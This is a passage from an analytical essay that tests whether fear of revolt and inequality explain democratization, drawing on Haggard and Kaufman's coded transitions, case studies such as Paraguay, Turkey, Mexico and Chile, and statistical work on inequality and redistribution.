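On the Gini measure, the share rises steadily with inequality, which conflicts with both theories. The poor have more to gain from democracy in an unequal country, and so more reason to protest, but both theories also expect the rich to choose repression where inequality is very high. Distributive-conflict transitions should therefore be rare in the most unequal third, but they are more common there than in either of the other two.

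Either theory could still be right if repression happened to be very damaging to elites in places like Bolivia and Brazil. But then the explanation would depend mostly on the size of that damage, which nobody has measured.

Ambiguous cases account for much of the rise. They make up six of the 12 cases in the most unequal third, including Armenia, Benin and Malawi. Without them, the shares are 25, 32 and 38 percent, or five transitions in the most equal third and six in each of the others. With so few cases, the small increase means little, but the share still doesn't fall in the most unequal third, where both theories predict it should.

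Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits better when inequality is measured by capital's share of income. The most equal third had 4 distributive-conflict transitions, the middle third had 16 and the least equal third had 8, which is roughly the upside-down U they predict. With the family-farm measure, the counts are 12, 11 and 12, so they barely vary with inequality.

The three measures give different results because they rank countries very differently. Indonesia is in the most unequal third by capital's share, the middle third by the Gini coefficient and the most equal third by family farms. Latvia and Ukraine are among the most unequal by family farms, presumably because Soviet collective farms don't count as family farms. But neither country had landlords who would have feared the voters.

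These numbers also don't give the chance of a transition at each level of inequality. Calculating that would require dividing by the number of autocracies in each third, and the thirds include countries that were already democratic. The table shows that many distributive-conflict transitions took place where the theories predict that the rich would use force, but it is too crude to establish the shape of the curve.

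### Adding the years to 2008

Haggard and Kaufman extended their dataset to 2008 for a 2016 book. In the accompanying codebook, Haggard and colleagues count 42 of the 79 transitions in CGV (53.2 percent) and 36 of the 73 in Polity (49.3 percent) as distributive-conflict transitions.

The drop was larger in the later years than these totals suggest. After 2000, only 6 of 14 transitions in CGV and 4 of 16 in Polity were distributive-conflict transitions. These include Georgia in 2004 and Nepal a few years later. Many of the other late Polity transitions were modest improvements in countries that already held multiparty elections, such as Kenya in 2002 and Malaysia in 2008. The drop may therefore reflect which countries were still below the cutoff more than any change in how dictators fall.

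For the years up to 2000, the codebook lists 32 distributive-conflict transitions in Polity, where the article had 33, so the researchers seem to have changed their minds about one case. They also report mistakenly leaving out Slovenia's 1991 transition. Neither the changed case nor the omission moves the result by more than a couple of percentage points.

### How far to trust the count

Haggard and Kaufman researched the cases themselves and consulted each other on every decision. That helped them apply the rule consistently, but it means there are no independent sets of codings to compare. They knew which theory they were testing and how each decision would affect the result. Country and regional experts reviewed the codings, especially the ambiguous ones, and the published case notes let other researchers challenge any decision.

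The doubtful cases give little evidence that Haggard and colleagues were biased against the theory. They put Armenia in the distributive group on weak grounds, and they overruled specialists who wanted to take the nationalist movements out. They are more likely to have undercounted distributive transitions when judging potential threats, because they had to decide how recent a mobilization must be to count. Albania had mass protests in 1997, during a financial crisis. Its parties reached a settlement in 2001 and 2002, and Haggard and colleagues classed the resulting Polity transition as elite-led because the conflicts by then were within the elite and European institutions were pressing for a deal. But politicians who had lived through the 1997 protests may still have had them in mind. A researcher who gave more weight to such memories would count a higher share of transitions as distributive.

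Even with better coding, the share of transitions that followed a threat from below would not tell us how much such a threat raises the chance of a transition. Suppose that autocracies ruled for a total of 1,000 years across all countries, and that 65 of those years brought a transition, 36 of them with a threat from below. The share is then 55 percent, however many of the 1,000 years had a threat. If 100 of them did, a transition followed in 36 percent of the years with a threat and about 3 percent of the years without one, so threats would matter a great deal. If 550 of them did, the chance was between 6 and 7 percent either way, and threats would seem to make no difference.

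Reading the cases helps with this. A historian can often see that a general resigned because of the strikes and not just during them. But Haggard and Kaufman selected only countries where a transition took place, so their data leave out uprisings that rulers crushed. Boix expects many of these, especially in very unequal countries, as do Acemoglu and Robinson.

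## How democracy came without a threat from below

Across the CGV and Polity lists, Haggard and colleagues classify 58 transitions between 1980 and 2008 as elite-led. Some countries appear more than once, often because the two lists date their transitions to different years.

| Route | What happened | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Elite displacement | Rivals from the country's own elite removed the rulers and then began to democratize | 15 |
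| Pre-emptive | The rulers began the process themselves | 18 |
| Institutional | The rulers kept to constitutional limits, or allowed elections, that they had set up earlier | 20 |
| Foreign military intervention | Foreign forces removed the rulers | 4 |
| Mixed | Chile, which combined several routes | 1 |

A defender of the distributive-conflict theories can't explain these transitions just by replying that the elites had little to lose from democracy. In the most equal of the three example countries above, the rich also had little to lose, and they kept power because nobody was threatening them. Whether an elite-led transition fits the theories therefore depends on both what the elites expected to keep and what they would have lost by refusing.

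### A coup inside the ruling party

General Alfredo Stroessner had ruled Paraguay since 1954. By 1988 he was 76, and army officers and politicians in his Colorado party were worrying about who would succeed him. One faction, the "traditionalists", wanted the regime to stop depending on one man so that the party could stay in power after he was gone. Stroessner's second in command, General Andrés Rodríguez, took their side and overthrew him in 1989.

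Three months later Rodríguez held an election, let the opposition take part, and won more than 70 percent of the vote. The Colorados kept an overwhelming majority in the legislature. In 1992 an elected assembly adopted a constitution that limited presidents to a single five-year term, as the traditionalists wanted. The Colorado candidate won the 1993 presidential election, which was generally free and fair, although the military had threatened a coup if the party lost.

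The people who overthrew Stroessner thus expected to keep nearly everything, and they did. Paraguay fits Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model in that the elite had little to lose from democracy. But in the model, elites democratize because they fear revolt by the poor, and mass protest never threatened Stroessner's regime. The people who overthrew him feared a fight over the succession and, to a lesser extent, diplomatic isolation, because the Reagan administration had been pressing Paraguay to democratize since 1985. The model treats the rich as a single player, so it can't represent a succession struggle.

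Several of the other 14 cases fit the "elite displacement" label less well. In the Central African Republic, General Kolingba threw out the results of an election in 1992 and let another go ahead in 1993. Haggard and colleagues think French pressure was decisive in making him accept the second result. In Suriname, the military removed a civilian government in December 1990 and held new elections five months later, after a strong reaction from the Netherlands, which supported the country's economy. In both cases, foreign governments played a larger role than domestic rivals. The count of 15 therefore probably overstates how often rival elites brought democracy and understates the effect of outside pressure.

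### Rulers who opened the system themselves

Turkey's generals seized power in 1980, after years of violence between left and right, and said they would stay only for a limited time. They arrested the main political leaders and brutally repressed the unions. In 1981 they appointed an assembly to write a constitution, which they put to a referendum the next year. When they allowed parties to form again in early 1983, they vetoed most of the new ones. The only opposition party they let run, the Motherland Party, then beat the candidate they favoured. The result surprised them, but they handed over power.

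They could accept the result because the new institutions gave them a veto over important areas of policy. Haggard and colleagues found no sign that fear of mass protest influenced their decision.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, repression is an alternative to democratization. The Turkish generals repressed first and then democratized. Crushing the left may have reduced what the rich stood to lose from democracy, since no party that wanted heavy redistribution could win. That would explain why the generals thought it safe to give up power, but not why they gave it up, since they had already removed the threat. They may have had their own reasons for returning to barracks, but the model can't account for these because it assumes that soldiers only serve the rich.

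Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, managed a slower opening. In 1986 President Chiang Ching-kuo decided on political reform, and opposition politicians risked founding a party. The government lifted martial law in 1987. In 1991 the National Assembly repealed the emergency provisions that had underpinned authoritarian rule, and the Kuomintang overwhelmingly won the election that December. Its victory helped President Lee Teng-hui pass reforms that also satisfied interests within his party. Voters elected a president directly for the first time in 1996.

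Taiwan's opposition did put pressure on the government. Taiwan was also isolated diplomatically and competing politically with mainland China, so the government stood to lose something by refusing to reform. But there is strong evidence that the Kuomintang expected to do well in free elections. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) cites Dan Slater and Joseph Wong for the idea that rulers may democratize because they expect to dominate a competitive system, and the Kuomintang's behaviour fits this idea. Such a party expects to lose little from democracy, as the models require, but the reason is that it is popular or well organized. The level of inequality and the mobility of wealth, which determine the expected loss in the models, may have little to do with it.

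Rulers can also allow free elections that they wrongly expect to win. Cape Verde's ruling party legalized opposition parties in 1990, when it faced no organized opposition inside the country. It wanted to appeal to foreign donors and believed that it would win the first elections, but it lost both the presidency and the parliament. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich know what democracy will cost them, but a party that has never faced a free election has to guess how it will do.

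### Gradual change in Mexico

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had dominated Mexico for decades when blatant fraud in the 1988 presidential election brought protests from across the political spectrum. In 1990 the government created an electoral commission, and gradually gave it control of elections over the next six years. The PRI lost its majority in Congress in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

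Poorer Mexicans in the southern state of Chiapas rebelled in the Zapatista uprising of 1994, which added to the pressure for reform. But the major unions stayed tied to the ruling party, and rural unrest never threatened its hold on power. The government negotiated the reforms mainly with the National Action Party, a centre-right party backed by business elites and parts of the middle class. According to Haggard and Kaufman, this party wanted less redistribution than the government did.

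The PRI presumably expected to go on winning most elections. It also had something to lose by refusing credible elections, because it was running short of patronage and would have had little else to justify its rule. In distributive-conflict models, the wealthy defend a dictatorship against people who want redistribution, but in Mexico many of the wealthy supported the opposition. They had little reason to fear a democracy that their own party was likely to govern.

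Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that people who are getting richer demand democracy to protect themselves from the state, which makes democratization without a threat from below less surprising. In their model, a landed elite governs alone and can seize part of everybody else's income. As industry grows, its owners have more to lose and more money to fight with, so the landed elite may give them political rights to avoid a rebellion. The poor play no part in the basic version. Ansell and Samuels point out that Britain's Gini coefficient was 0.51 when it extended the vote in 1867, while China's was only 0.24 in 1880 because nearly everyone was equally poor. Mexico fits this account loosely, since business groups there were mostly unhappy about repeated economic crises. The theory also still relies on a threat of revolt, though from richer people.

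The institutional route has the most cases, but it is the weakest evidence against the distributive-conflict theories. Nearly all of these countries already held multiparty elections, and at least 10 of the 20 cases occurred in countries that had already been through a distributive-conflict transition. In Malawi, student protests and international pressure forced out the long-time ruler Hastings Banda in 1994. His elected successor, Bakili Muluzi, later sought the right to a third term but gave up when churches, foreign governments and rivals in his own party objected. The 2004 election counts as a second, elite-led transition, but there might have been no term limit to defend without the protests ten years earlier.

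This problem mostly affects Polity, where 19 of the 37 elite-led transitions are institutional. In CGV only 4 of 37 are institutional, so most of its elite-led transitions need some other explanation.

### When foreign troops decided the matter

Manuel Noriega, who commanded Panama's military, had controlled the country from behind a civilian government since 1983. In May 1989 the opposition candidate, Guillermo Endara, appeared to have won the presidential election by a wide margin. Noriega annulled the election and tolerated a brutal attack on Endara. Some officers tried and failed to overthrow Noriega in October. In December the United States invaded, captured him and disbanded his forces, and Endara became president.

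Haggard and colleagues trace the US invasion of Panama mainly to disputes that had little to do with democracy. The CIA had once paid Noriega, and his links to drug trafficking had become embarrassing for the US government.

Noriega planned to give up nothing, so Panama is not evidence about elites who accept democracy because they lose little by it. Until the invasion, he behaved roughly as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect of a ruler who can easily repress opposition, since protest was limited and force was working. But the case counts against the claim that dictators give way only to a threat from below, because the invasion ended his rule.

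Haiti is closer to the models. Its military ruler negotiated his departure in 1994 while an international force of 21,000 troops prepared to land. Like the rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, he yielded to a threat he could not defeat, but the threat came from abroad. Haggard and colleagues also put Grenada and Cyprus in this group, although the 2012 article attributes the Cypriot transition to political and economic pressure from abroad.

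### Why Chile fits no single route

Chile faced a real threat from below several years before its transition. During the economic crisis of 1982 and 1983, unions and opposition parties led huge demonstrations against General Augusto Pinochet. The protests died down after 1984, though radical groups still favoured armed struggle. When the government discovered a plot to assassinate Pinochet in 1986, it cracked down on the opposition.

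The opposition's leaders then decided to fight the regime under its own rules. Pinochet's constitution required a referendum in 1988 on whether he should stay in power. The opposition registered voters, campaigned against him and won. In 1989 its leaders negotiated constitutional changes with the government, and their candidate won the presidential election later that year.

Chile's outgoing elite kept considerable power. The military exercised its veto through a national security council, the departing ruler could appoint some senators, and legal guarantees limited what the next government could do. The Chilean right therefore had good reason to think it could tolerate democracy, and in this respect Chile fits the theories better than any other case here.

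By 1988 Chile's government had survived the demonstrations and suppressed its opponents, so fear of a revolt is a poor explanation for why it accepted defeat in the referendum. Haggard and colleagues call the transition elite-led because the protests had no direct effect on the final negotiations. But the protests had allowed the opposition parties to reorganize after a decade underground or in exile, and those parties won the referendum. If they could not have reorganized without the demonstrations, the threat from below mattered even though it had failed at the time. A researcher could reasonably class Chile as either an elite-led or a distributive-conflict transition.

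### How often rulers meant to give up power

Pinochet had expected to win the referendum. Treisman argues that most democratizations happened because rulers trying to hold on to power made mistakes like his. He studied 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of democratization. He summarized each episode based on the work of historians and other analysts. He then rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that various theories explained the episode, and how likely it was that an error by the rulers had contributed.

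In all the theories he tested, rulers choose democracy on purpose. They want to prevent a revolution (Acemoglu and Robinson's theory), get citizens to fight in a war, make politicians provide public services instead of patronage, win support against a rival faction, or end a deadlock between social groups. Depending on the definition of democracy, at least one of these theories probably fitted in 22 to 39 percent of cases. The deadlock theory fitted most often, in 12 to 24 percent, so Acemoglu and Robinson's fitted no more often than that. Mistakes probably contributed in 67 to 85 percent of cases.

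Haggard and Kaufman found a threat from below in a much larger share of cases than Treisman did, partly because Treisman covers two centuries and partly because he requires more evidence. He looked for unrest over economic demands, and also for signs that the reform gave the poor a political voice, that redistribution then increased and the protests faded, and that the rich did not quickly reverse these changes. We would expect these signs if democracy solves the commitment problem, an idea Haggard and Kaufman did not test. Treisman found that unrest was common before democratization but that few cases showed the other signs.

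By a mistake, Treisman means choosing one course when another feasible one had a better expected result, given the true odds. A sensible gamble that fails doesn't count, and neither does democratizing in the hope of dominating free elections. His examples include:

- King Louis-Philippe of France, who underestimated his opponents in 1848 and neither compromised nor used force until it was too late.
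- General Galtieri of Argentina, who started a war that he expected to win.
- Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions were meant to strengthen the Soviet regime and weakened it instead.
- The elites around the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, who trusted King Juan Carlos and Adolfo Suárez to preserve the system.

Argentina is also one of Haggard and Kaufman's clear distributive-conflict transitions, so the same transition can involve both a mistake by the rulers and a threat from below. On some definitions, up to 49 percent of democratizations followed the forcible removal of the rulers. Treisman thinks that in nearly all of these, a mistake either set off the revolt or allowed it to succeed. The poor may have been essential in many such cases, but they were overthrowing rulers who had misjudged them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of democratization, rulers judge the threat correctly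 and concede in time.

The figures for mistakes are less reliable than those for deliberate choice. It is easy to find something that a fallen ruler should have done differently, and Treisman admits that errors are hard to separate from cases where no better option existed. Like Haggard and Kaufman, he studied only episodes that ended in democratization, so his data can't show how much a mistake raises the chance of democratization. But even if he counted far too many cases as mistakes, the theories of deliberate choice would still fit far fewer than half of the cases.

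### Divided elites, outside pressure and confidence

Paraguay had all the conditions that recur in these cases. Its elite was divided, a foreign power was pressing for change, and the winning faction was confident that it would survive elections. Other countries had only some of these conditions. Foreign pressure was enough in Panama, where Noriega had no intention of leaving. In Turkey, the generals' confidence seems to have mattered most. In Mexico, business opposition and quarrels within the ruling party over patronage mattered more than foreign pressure.

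There is some statistical evidence that disruption at the top matters. Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, reviews research on why richer autocracies are more likely to democratize but often do so only after a long delay. He estimates that tenfold higher income per person raises an autocracy's chance of adopting competitive elections by 69 percentage points over twenty years. Over a single year, the estimate is 1.5 points and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wealth seems to make a country ready for democracy but not to determine when the transition happens.

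The political scientist Michael Miller argued in 2012 that the violent removal of a leader often creates the opportunity for democratization. In his view, a strong and united autocracy can withstand the pressures that come with economic development. Coups and revolutions are signs that a regime is divided, and divided regimes in richer countries tend to give way to democracy. Treisman's earlier work found the same pattern after any change of leader, including a natural death in office. Economic crises had this effect only when they led to a change of leader.

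That last result fits poorly with the theory that recessions bring democracy by giving the poor less to lose from revolt, because frightened rulers could also make concessions and stay in office. It doesn't rule the theory out, since protests during a crisis may bring the leader down. A change of leader also doesn't guarantee that democracy will follow or last. Mauritania's army overthrew its ruler in 2005 and, partly to satisfy foreign donors, held an election in 2007. The presidential guard removed the winner in 2008 after he tried to dismiss senior officers. Miller's argument gives little reason to expect democracy to last in a country as poor as Mauritania.

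The elites' confidence may depend on the absence of a threat from below. As Haggard and Kaufman point out, elites can control a transition more easily when the poor have no unions or parties of their own. Elites can then buy votes and hand out favours to keep control of politics even after they allow free elections. In such countries a weak and disorganized poor population may make democracy more likely, the reverse of what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. That weakness also makes the poor less likely to get much from democracy when it comes.

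## Whether inequality predicts democracy, and democracy redistribution

Unlike the case histories, statistical studies include autocracies that survived, so they can show whether democracy comes more often to equal or unequal countries. Most of these studies support neither Boix, who predicts that transitions become steadily rarer as inequality rises, nor Acemoglu and Robinson, who predict that transitions are most common at middling levels of inequality. Research on what happens after democratization also fits the theories poorly, because democracies collect more tax but do not reliably make incomes more equal.

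### Inequality and the chance of a transition

Boix tested his own theory. According to Ansell and Samuels, he had income inequality data only for 1950 to 1990. For earlier periods he used land inequality, measured by the share of farmland in family farms, and proxies for income distribution. His results supported his theory, but he did not control for lasting differences between countries, such as religion or colonial history, which can affect both inequality and democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson's book relies on case studies and contains no statistical test.

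Ansell and Samuels ran similar regressions with more data on incomes. In their theory, people who are getting richer demand protection against the state, so income inequality should help democracy, while land inequality should hinder it. One of their datasets covers 55 countries from 1850 to 1993, and the other covers more than twice as many countries but starts in 1955. They measured land inequality by multiplying the share of farmland outside family farms by the share of people living in the countryside, because large estates matter more where many people work on them.

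In the longer dataset, an autocracy at the 97th percentile of income inequality was four to six times as likely to democratize in a given year as one at the 3rd percentile. For land inequality, an autocracy at the 97th percentile was eight to twelve times less likely to democratize than one at the 3rd.

The land result fits Boix as well as Acemoglu and Robinson, since they all expect landowners to resist democracy. The income result contradicts Boix outright, but it isn't robust. When Ansell and Samuels controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same year, neither kind of inequality had a statistically significant effect. That test also dropped a third of their cases, so it may have been too demanding. In the data from 1955 onwards, with a yes-or-no measure of democracy, income inequality had only a weakly significant effect and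 land inequality had no significant effect.

Houle (2009), in *Inequality and Democracy*, measured inequality by capital's share of manufacturing income from 1960 to 2000 and found that it had no net effect on transitions to democracy. As inequality rose, transitions neither became steadily less likely nor became more likely and then less likely. He argues that inequality makes the poor demand democracy more strongly and the rich resist it more strongly, and that these effects roughly cancel out. He also objects that distributive-conflict theories don't apply to transitions from above and ignore how hard it is for large groups to organize.

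The best statistical support for Acemoglu and Robinson comes from *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered* (Freeman and Quinn 2012), which separates autocracies after the Second World War by how open they were to international finance. In closed autocracies, democratization was most likely at middle levels of inequality, as Acemoglu and Robinson predict, while in open ones it became more likely as inequality rose.

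Freeman and Quinn argue that rich people who can invest abroad have less to lose from democracy at home and, because they own different assets, find it harder to act together against it. This is close to Boix's argument about mobile wealth, but Boix would expect inequality to become less of an obstacle in open economies, not to make democracy more likely. The positive relationship between inequality and democratization in these economies makes sense if openness weakens the resistance of the rich while the poor in unequal countries still want democracy more. But autocracies that opened their financial systems may also have differed from closed ones in other ways that could explain the relationship, such as their dependence on Western governments.

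More equal countries are more democratic on average, as Haggard and Kaufman note. Houle's other finding, that unequal democracies break down more often, could explain this even if inequality has little net effect on transitions to democracy. Suppose every autocracy has a 3 percent chance of democratizing each year, however unequal it is, while equal democracies have a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year and unequal ones have a 3 percent chance. In the long run, equal countries would be democratic 75 percent of the time and unequal ones 50 percent. Comparing countries at a single point in time would then show a strong link between equality and democracy, even though inequality had no effect on transitions to democracy.

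Even the link with the level of democracy is doubtful. Leipziger, Skaaning and Thorsen used several statistical methods and several measures of inequality and democracy for the years 1960 to 2020, and found that income inequality did not robustly predict how well countries met the institutional standards of democracy. Their study covers changes in the quality of democracy as well as transitions, so it tests the theories less directly than Houle's does.

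### What the measures of inequality leave out

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The Gini coefficient usually comes from household surveys and covers all differences in income, including those between workers. A country where engineers earn twenty times as much as labourers can have a high Gini even if factory owners keep only a small share of their factories' income. Capital's share of manufacturing income measures the split between owners and workers, but leaves out farms, government jobs and the gap between engineers and labourers. The family-farm measure covers only land, so it is a poor measure of inequality in a country whose richest people own banks.

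The best measure of inequality for testing these theories depends on who rules. When landowners ruled El Salvador, land inequality was probably the best guide to what they could lose. For Argentina or South Korea, capital's share of income seems a better guide. Niger had few landlords or factory owners, and its main economic divide was probably between people with regular salaries and everyone else. A regression that uses one measure for all these countries will mismeasure what rulers could lose in some of them.

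The data also have large gaps. Ansell and Samuels, like Boix, filled them by drawing a straight line between the years with figures. If a country has figures only for 1980 and 1995 and democratizes in 1990, its estimated inequality in 1989 depends partly on the 1995 figure, which was recorded after democracy arrived. Where democratization made incomes less equal, as it did in much of Eastern Europe, this method makes inequality appear to rise before the transition. That could explain part, but probably not all, of the positive link between income inequality and democracy.

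### Why an upside-down U would be hard to find

Acemoglu and Robinson predict that democratization is most likely at middling inequality. Ansell and Samuels tested this by allowing the effect of inequality to change direction. The curvature was never significant at the 5 percent level, and a straight line fitted better. The estimated peak was at a Gini of about 0.53, which is higher than in about three-quarters of autocracies and so above the middling level the theory predicts.

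Ansell and Samuels conclude that the data do not support the theory. That conclusion is fair but limited, because so few autocracies have inequality above the peak that the estimates there are compatible with either a rising or a falling chance of democratization. Transitions are also rare, so any narrow range of inequality can contain only a handful.

There is a deeper problem. The peak's position depends on how much a revolution would destroy, which differs between countries. In the earlier three-country example, the rich democratized only within a narrow range of inequality. With the other numbers unchanged, a more or less destructive revolution moves that range:

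| Income that a revolution would destroy | Share earned by the rich at which they democratize |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20.3% to 20.6% |
| 28% | 29.0% to 30.3% |
| 35% | 37.0% to 40.0% |

These ranges don't overlap, so a regression that pooled equal numbers of all three kinds of country could easily find no hump, even if every country followed the theory exactly. Freeman and Quinn's result suggests that something like this happens with financial openness, because a study that pools open and closed autocracies averages a hump with a rising line.

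### What a null result can hide

Pooling is not the only way in which a real effect can disappear. The chance of a transition from below is the chance that the poor mount a threat times the chance that the rulers yield to it. Suppose these chances vary with inequality as follows:

| | Equal autocracies | Unequal autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threat from below in a year | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that rulers yield if there is a threat | 60% | 20% |
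| Chance of a transition in a year | 6% | 6% |

A regression on these numbers would show no effect of inequality, even though threats from below cause every transition and inequality strongly affects both steps. Houle's null result is therefore consistent with rulers fearing the poor and with inequality affecting what both sides do. For every six transitions, the unequal autocracies in this example see 24 crushed uprisings and the equal ones see four. We would therefore learn much more from counting uprisings and crackdowns than from counting transitions.

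The null result still counts against the theories, because each predicts a pattern that Houle did not find. A theory in which inequality matters is also little use to a forecaster if nobody can say whether inequality raises or lowers the chance of democracy in a given country.

### Why the theories need democracy to redistribute

If voters never raised taxes after getting the vote, the rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would lose nothing from democracy and would have no reason to resist it or stage a coup. But the poor would gain nothing either. They accept the vote only as a guarantee of future payments, so if they were ready to revolt, the vote would not stop them. Rulers who feared a revolution would have to repress it, so fear of revolt would never lead to democracy.

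Boix's theory has the same weakness. If voters take very little, the level of inequality and the mobility of wealth should hardly affect the rulers' choice.

### More tax, but no reliable fall in inequality

Democracies appear to redistribute more than autocracies. Dorsch and Maarek (2017), in *Democratization and the conditional dynamics of income distribution*, compiled data for 1960 to 2010. The average Gini, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 45.2 in democracies and 44.2 in autocracies before taxes and transfers, and 37.1 and 40.8 after them. But the democracies were also more than three times as rich, and rich countries can afford tax offices and pension systems that poor ones can't. Comparing the same country before and after it democratizes is a fairer test.

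*Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income but had no robust effect on inequality. The 2015 version reached the same conclusion about inequality. The result is more telling because Acemoglu and Robinson, the two best-known defenders of the commitment theory, helped produce it.

The rich may therefore lose from democracy even when the poor don't gain much. A landowner who pays more tax is worse off whether the government spends the money on the poor, officials' salaries or the army. The finding on tax gives some support to the claim that elites have reason to resist democracy, but less to the claim that democracy satisfies people who would otherwise revolt.

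Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons why democracy may fail to reduce inequality:

- The rich may capture it. In a column for VoxEU, they explain that elites can lose their formal monopoly on power and still control policy in practice, for example through lobbying.
- The middle class may get most of the benefits, if politicians compete mainly for its votes.
- Democracy may open careers and markets to people whom the old regime shut out. The most talented or best connected of them then get ahead, and inequality among the formerly excluded rises.

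They also found that inequality tends to rise after democratization where the economy has already industrialized, where land inequality is high, or where the middle class is not much better off than the poor. The last condition is hard to reconcile with Meltzer and Richard's model, in which middle earners who earn little more than the poor and far less than the rich should vote for a high tax.

The VoxEU column also cites some positive evidence. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 1999 that more democratic countries had higher manufacturing wages, and that wages made up a larger share of their national income, even after he allowed for productivity and income per person. Workers may gain from being free to join a union and strike, whatever happens to taxes. Household surveys might miss some of that gain, especially if factory workers were already better off than most people.

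### The effect may depend on how unequal the autocracy was

Dorsch and Maarek argue that democracy's average effect on inequality is close to zero because inequality falls in some countries and rises in others. Some autocracies were very unequal and others, notably communist ones, were very equal, and democracy may move both groups towards the middle.

They studied 66 changes between autocracy and democracy in 154 countries. Without regard to the starting point, they too found no significant effect. They then let the effect of democracy depend on the Gini about five years before the transition. Their estimate for the following year's change in the Gini is

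1.35 − 0.035 × Gini before the transition,

which is positive below a Gini of about 39 and negative above it. These changes build up slowly, with about half of the eventual effect arriving in the first six years. In the long run, democracy raises the Gini by about 4 points in an autocracy that started at 27, and lowers it by about 7 in one that started at 59. The table shows some of their cases.

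| Country and year of transition | Gini before | Change after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1991 | 19.7 | +8.0 |
| Hungary, 1989 | 21.5 | +8.7 |
| Poland, 1989 | 24.9 | +4.6 |
| Panama, 1990 | 47.3 | +4.3 |
| Brazil, 1985 | 55.1 | −3.8 |
| Malawi, 1994 | 58.7 | −18.4 |
| Zambia, 1991 | 61.3 | −7.7 |

The pattern is clear, though Panama doesn't fit it, and it holds without the formerly communist countries. Changes in inequality might bring about democracy rather than result from it, so a second analysis used the spread of democracy among a country's neighbours to predict when it would democratize. The results were similar.

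Measurement error remains a serious concern. If a survey overstates a country's inequality, the next survey will probably show a fall even if inequality hasn't changed. Malawi's recorded drop of 18 points in ten years would be extraordinary for a poor country with a small government, and some of it is probably this kind of error. Dorsch and Maarek ran placebo tests to check that their result didn't just reflect extreme values drifting back towards the average, and they consider it robust. Their list of transitions also includes South Africa in 1983, under apartheid, because their rule requires only a Polity score above zero and a rating of at least "partially free".

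If the result is right, elites in very unequal autocracies do have reason to fear democracy. But the change is almost as large in incomes before taxes and transfers as in incomes after them. Dorsch and Maarek find that democracy brings little change in direct redistribution. Instead, unequal countries invest more in state capacity and public services that may help the poor earn more, while equal countries free their markets. In Boix's model, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's, the rich fear a tax. Landlords might equally fear that schools and roads will let their labourers find better work, but such changes take years, and promising them may not persuade the labourers to call off a revolt.

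The estimated effects are also much smaller than the simple model implies. In the most unequal of the three example countries, the rich are a tenth of the population and earn half of the income, which gives a Gini of 40. The tax that the poor would choose lowers it to about 25. Dorsch and Maarek estimate that democratization lowers the Gini of an autocracy that starts at 40 by only about half a point in the long run. The example's numbers are not realistic enough for an exact comparison, and the autocracies in the data already had some taxes and transfers, but those details alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

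### Whether voters want it, and whether elites expected it

One possible explanation is that voters don't see redistribution as the point of democracy. *Is democracy about redistribution?* (Knutsen and Wegmann 2016) analysed surveys from around the world and found that many people associate democracy with redistribution, but surprisingly few consider it one of democracy's most important features. People with little education and people in lower classes were more likely to do so, as the theories would suggest, while people who had lived under communism were less likely to. But someone who defines democracy as free elections may still vote for higher taxes on the rich, so the surveys are only indirect evidence about what voters demand.

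Scholars also disagree about whether voters get what they want in rich democracies. Many studies of public opinion find that policy follows the preferences of the rich, and some scholars argue that governments can no longer tax capital because it would move abroad. Elkjaer and Iversen (2022) disagree, and their results suggest that democracy still broadly ensures that prosperity is shared. Even if they are right, established welfare states are a poor guide to what the rulers of Paraguay or Benin could expect from their voters around 1990.

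Defenders of the theories can also point to selection. If the rich accept democracy only where they expect it to cost them little, the democracies that exist will redistribute little, and the countries where voters would have taxed heavily will still be dictatorships. Weak redistribution after transitions is then compatible with a strong fear of redistribution before them. But selection explains the behaviour of the rich better than that of the poor, because a democracy that redistributes little can prevent a revolt only if the poor had little to gain from one.

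British politicians in 1832 also had no data on how mass electorates vote when they had to decide whether to extend the vote. A ruler who wrongly expected ruinous taxes would have resisted democracy just as hard as one who was right. By the 1980s, however, rulers could see from decades of elections in other countries that the rich usually kept most of their wealth. If they learned from this, fear of redistribution should have become a weaker reason to hold on to power.

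## Evidence that fear of revolt did extend the vote

Inequality is a poor predictor of when countries become democratic, but rulers may still have conceded democracy because they feared a revolt. People threaten governments over food prices, wages, national independence and rigged elections, and a ruler who expects to be overthrown has little reason to care which of these is the cause. The evidence that fear of revolt led to democracy is better than the evidence that inequality did, and the best of it comes from Europe before the Second World War.

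Nobody can measure fear directly, and a reform that follows riots may have had other causes. Reformers may have organized the riots in places where reform was already popular. The most useful studies therefore use threats that arose for reasons unrelated to local support for reform.

### Riots and the election of 1831

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to attack their employers' property. By the following spring, labourers across much of southern and eastern England had burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. Many of their targets received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", the name of a mythical avenger. A royal commission later attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment. There is little sign that campaigners for parliamentary reform organized the riots.

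At most 3 percent of the English population could vote, and in many places a landowner or other patron effectively chose the member of parliament. The Whigs, who took office under Earl Grey in November 1830, wanted to give the vote to more property owners and seats to the growing industrial cities. Most Tories opposed this. In March 1831 the reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey then asked the king for an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill.

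Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the Whigs and their few Radical allies did better in that election where there had been more riots. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies, an average of 9.5 per constituency. They also controlled for earlier election results, patronage and the local economy. On average, the Whigs and Radicals together won 42.9 percent of a constituency's seats in 1830 and 56.6 percent in 1831, a rise of 13.7 points.

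| Method | Estimated effect on the Whig share | Implied effect in the average constituency |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.47 points per riot | 4.5 points |
| Matching | About 14 points for more than one riot | 11 points |
| Distance from the first riots | 2.53 points per riot | 24 points |

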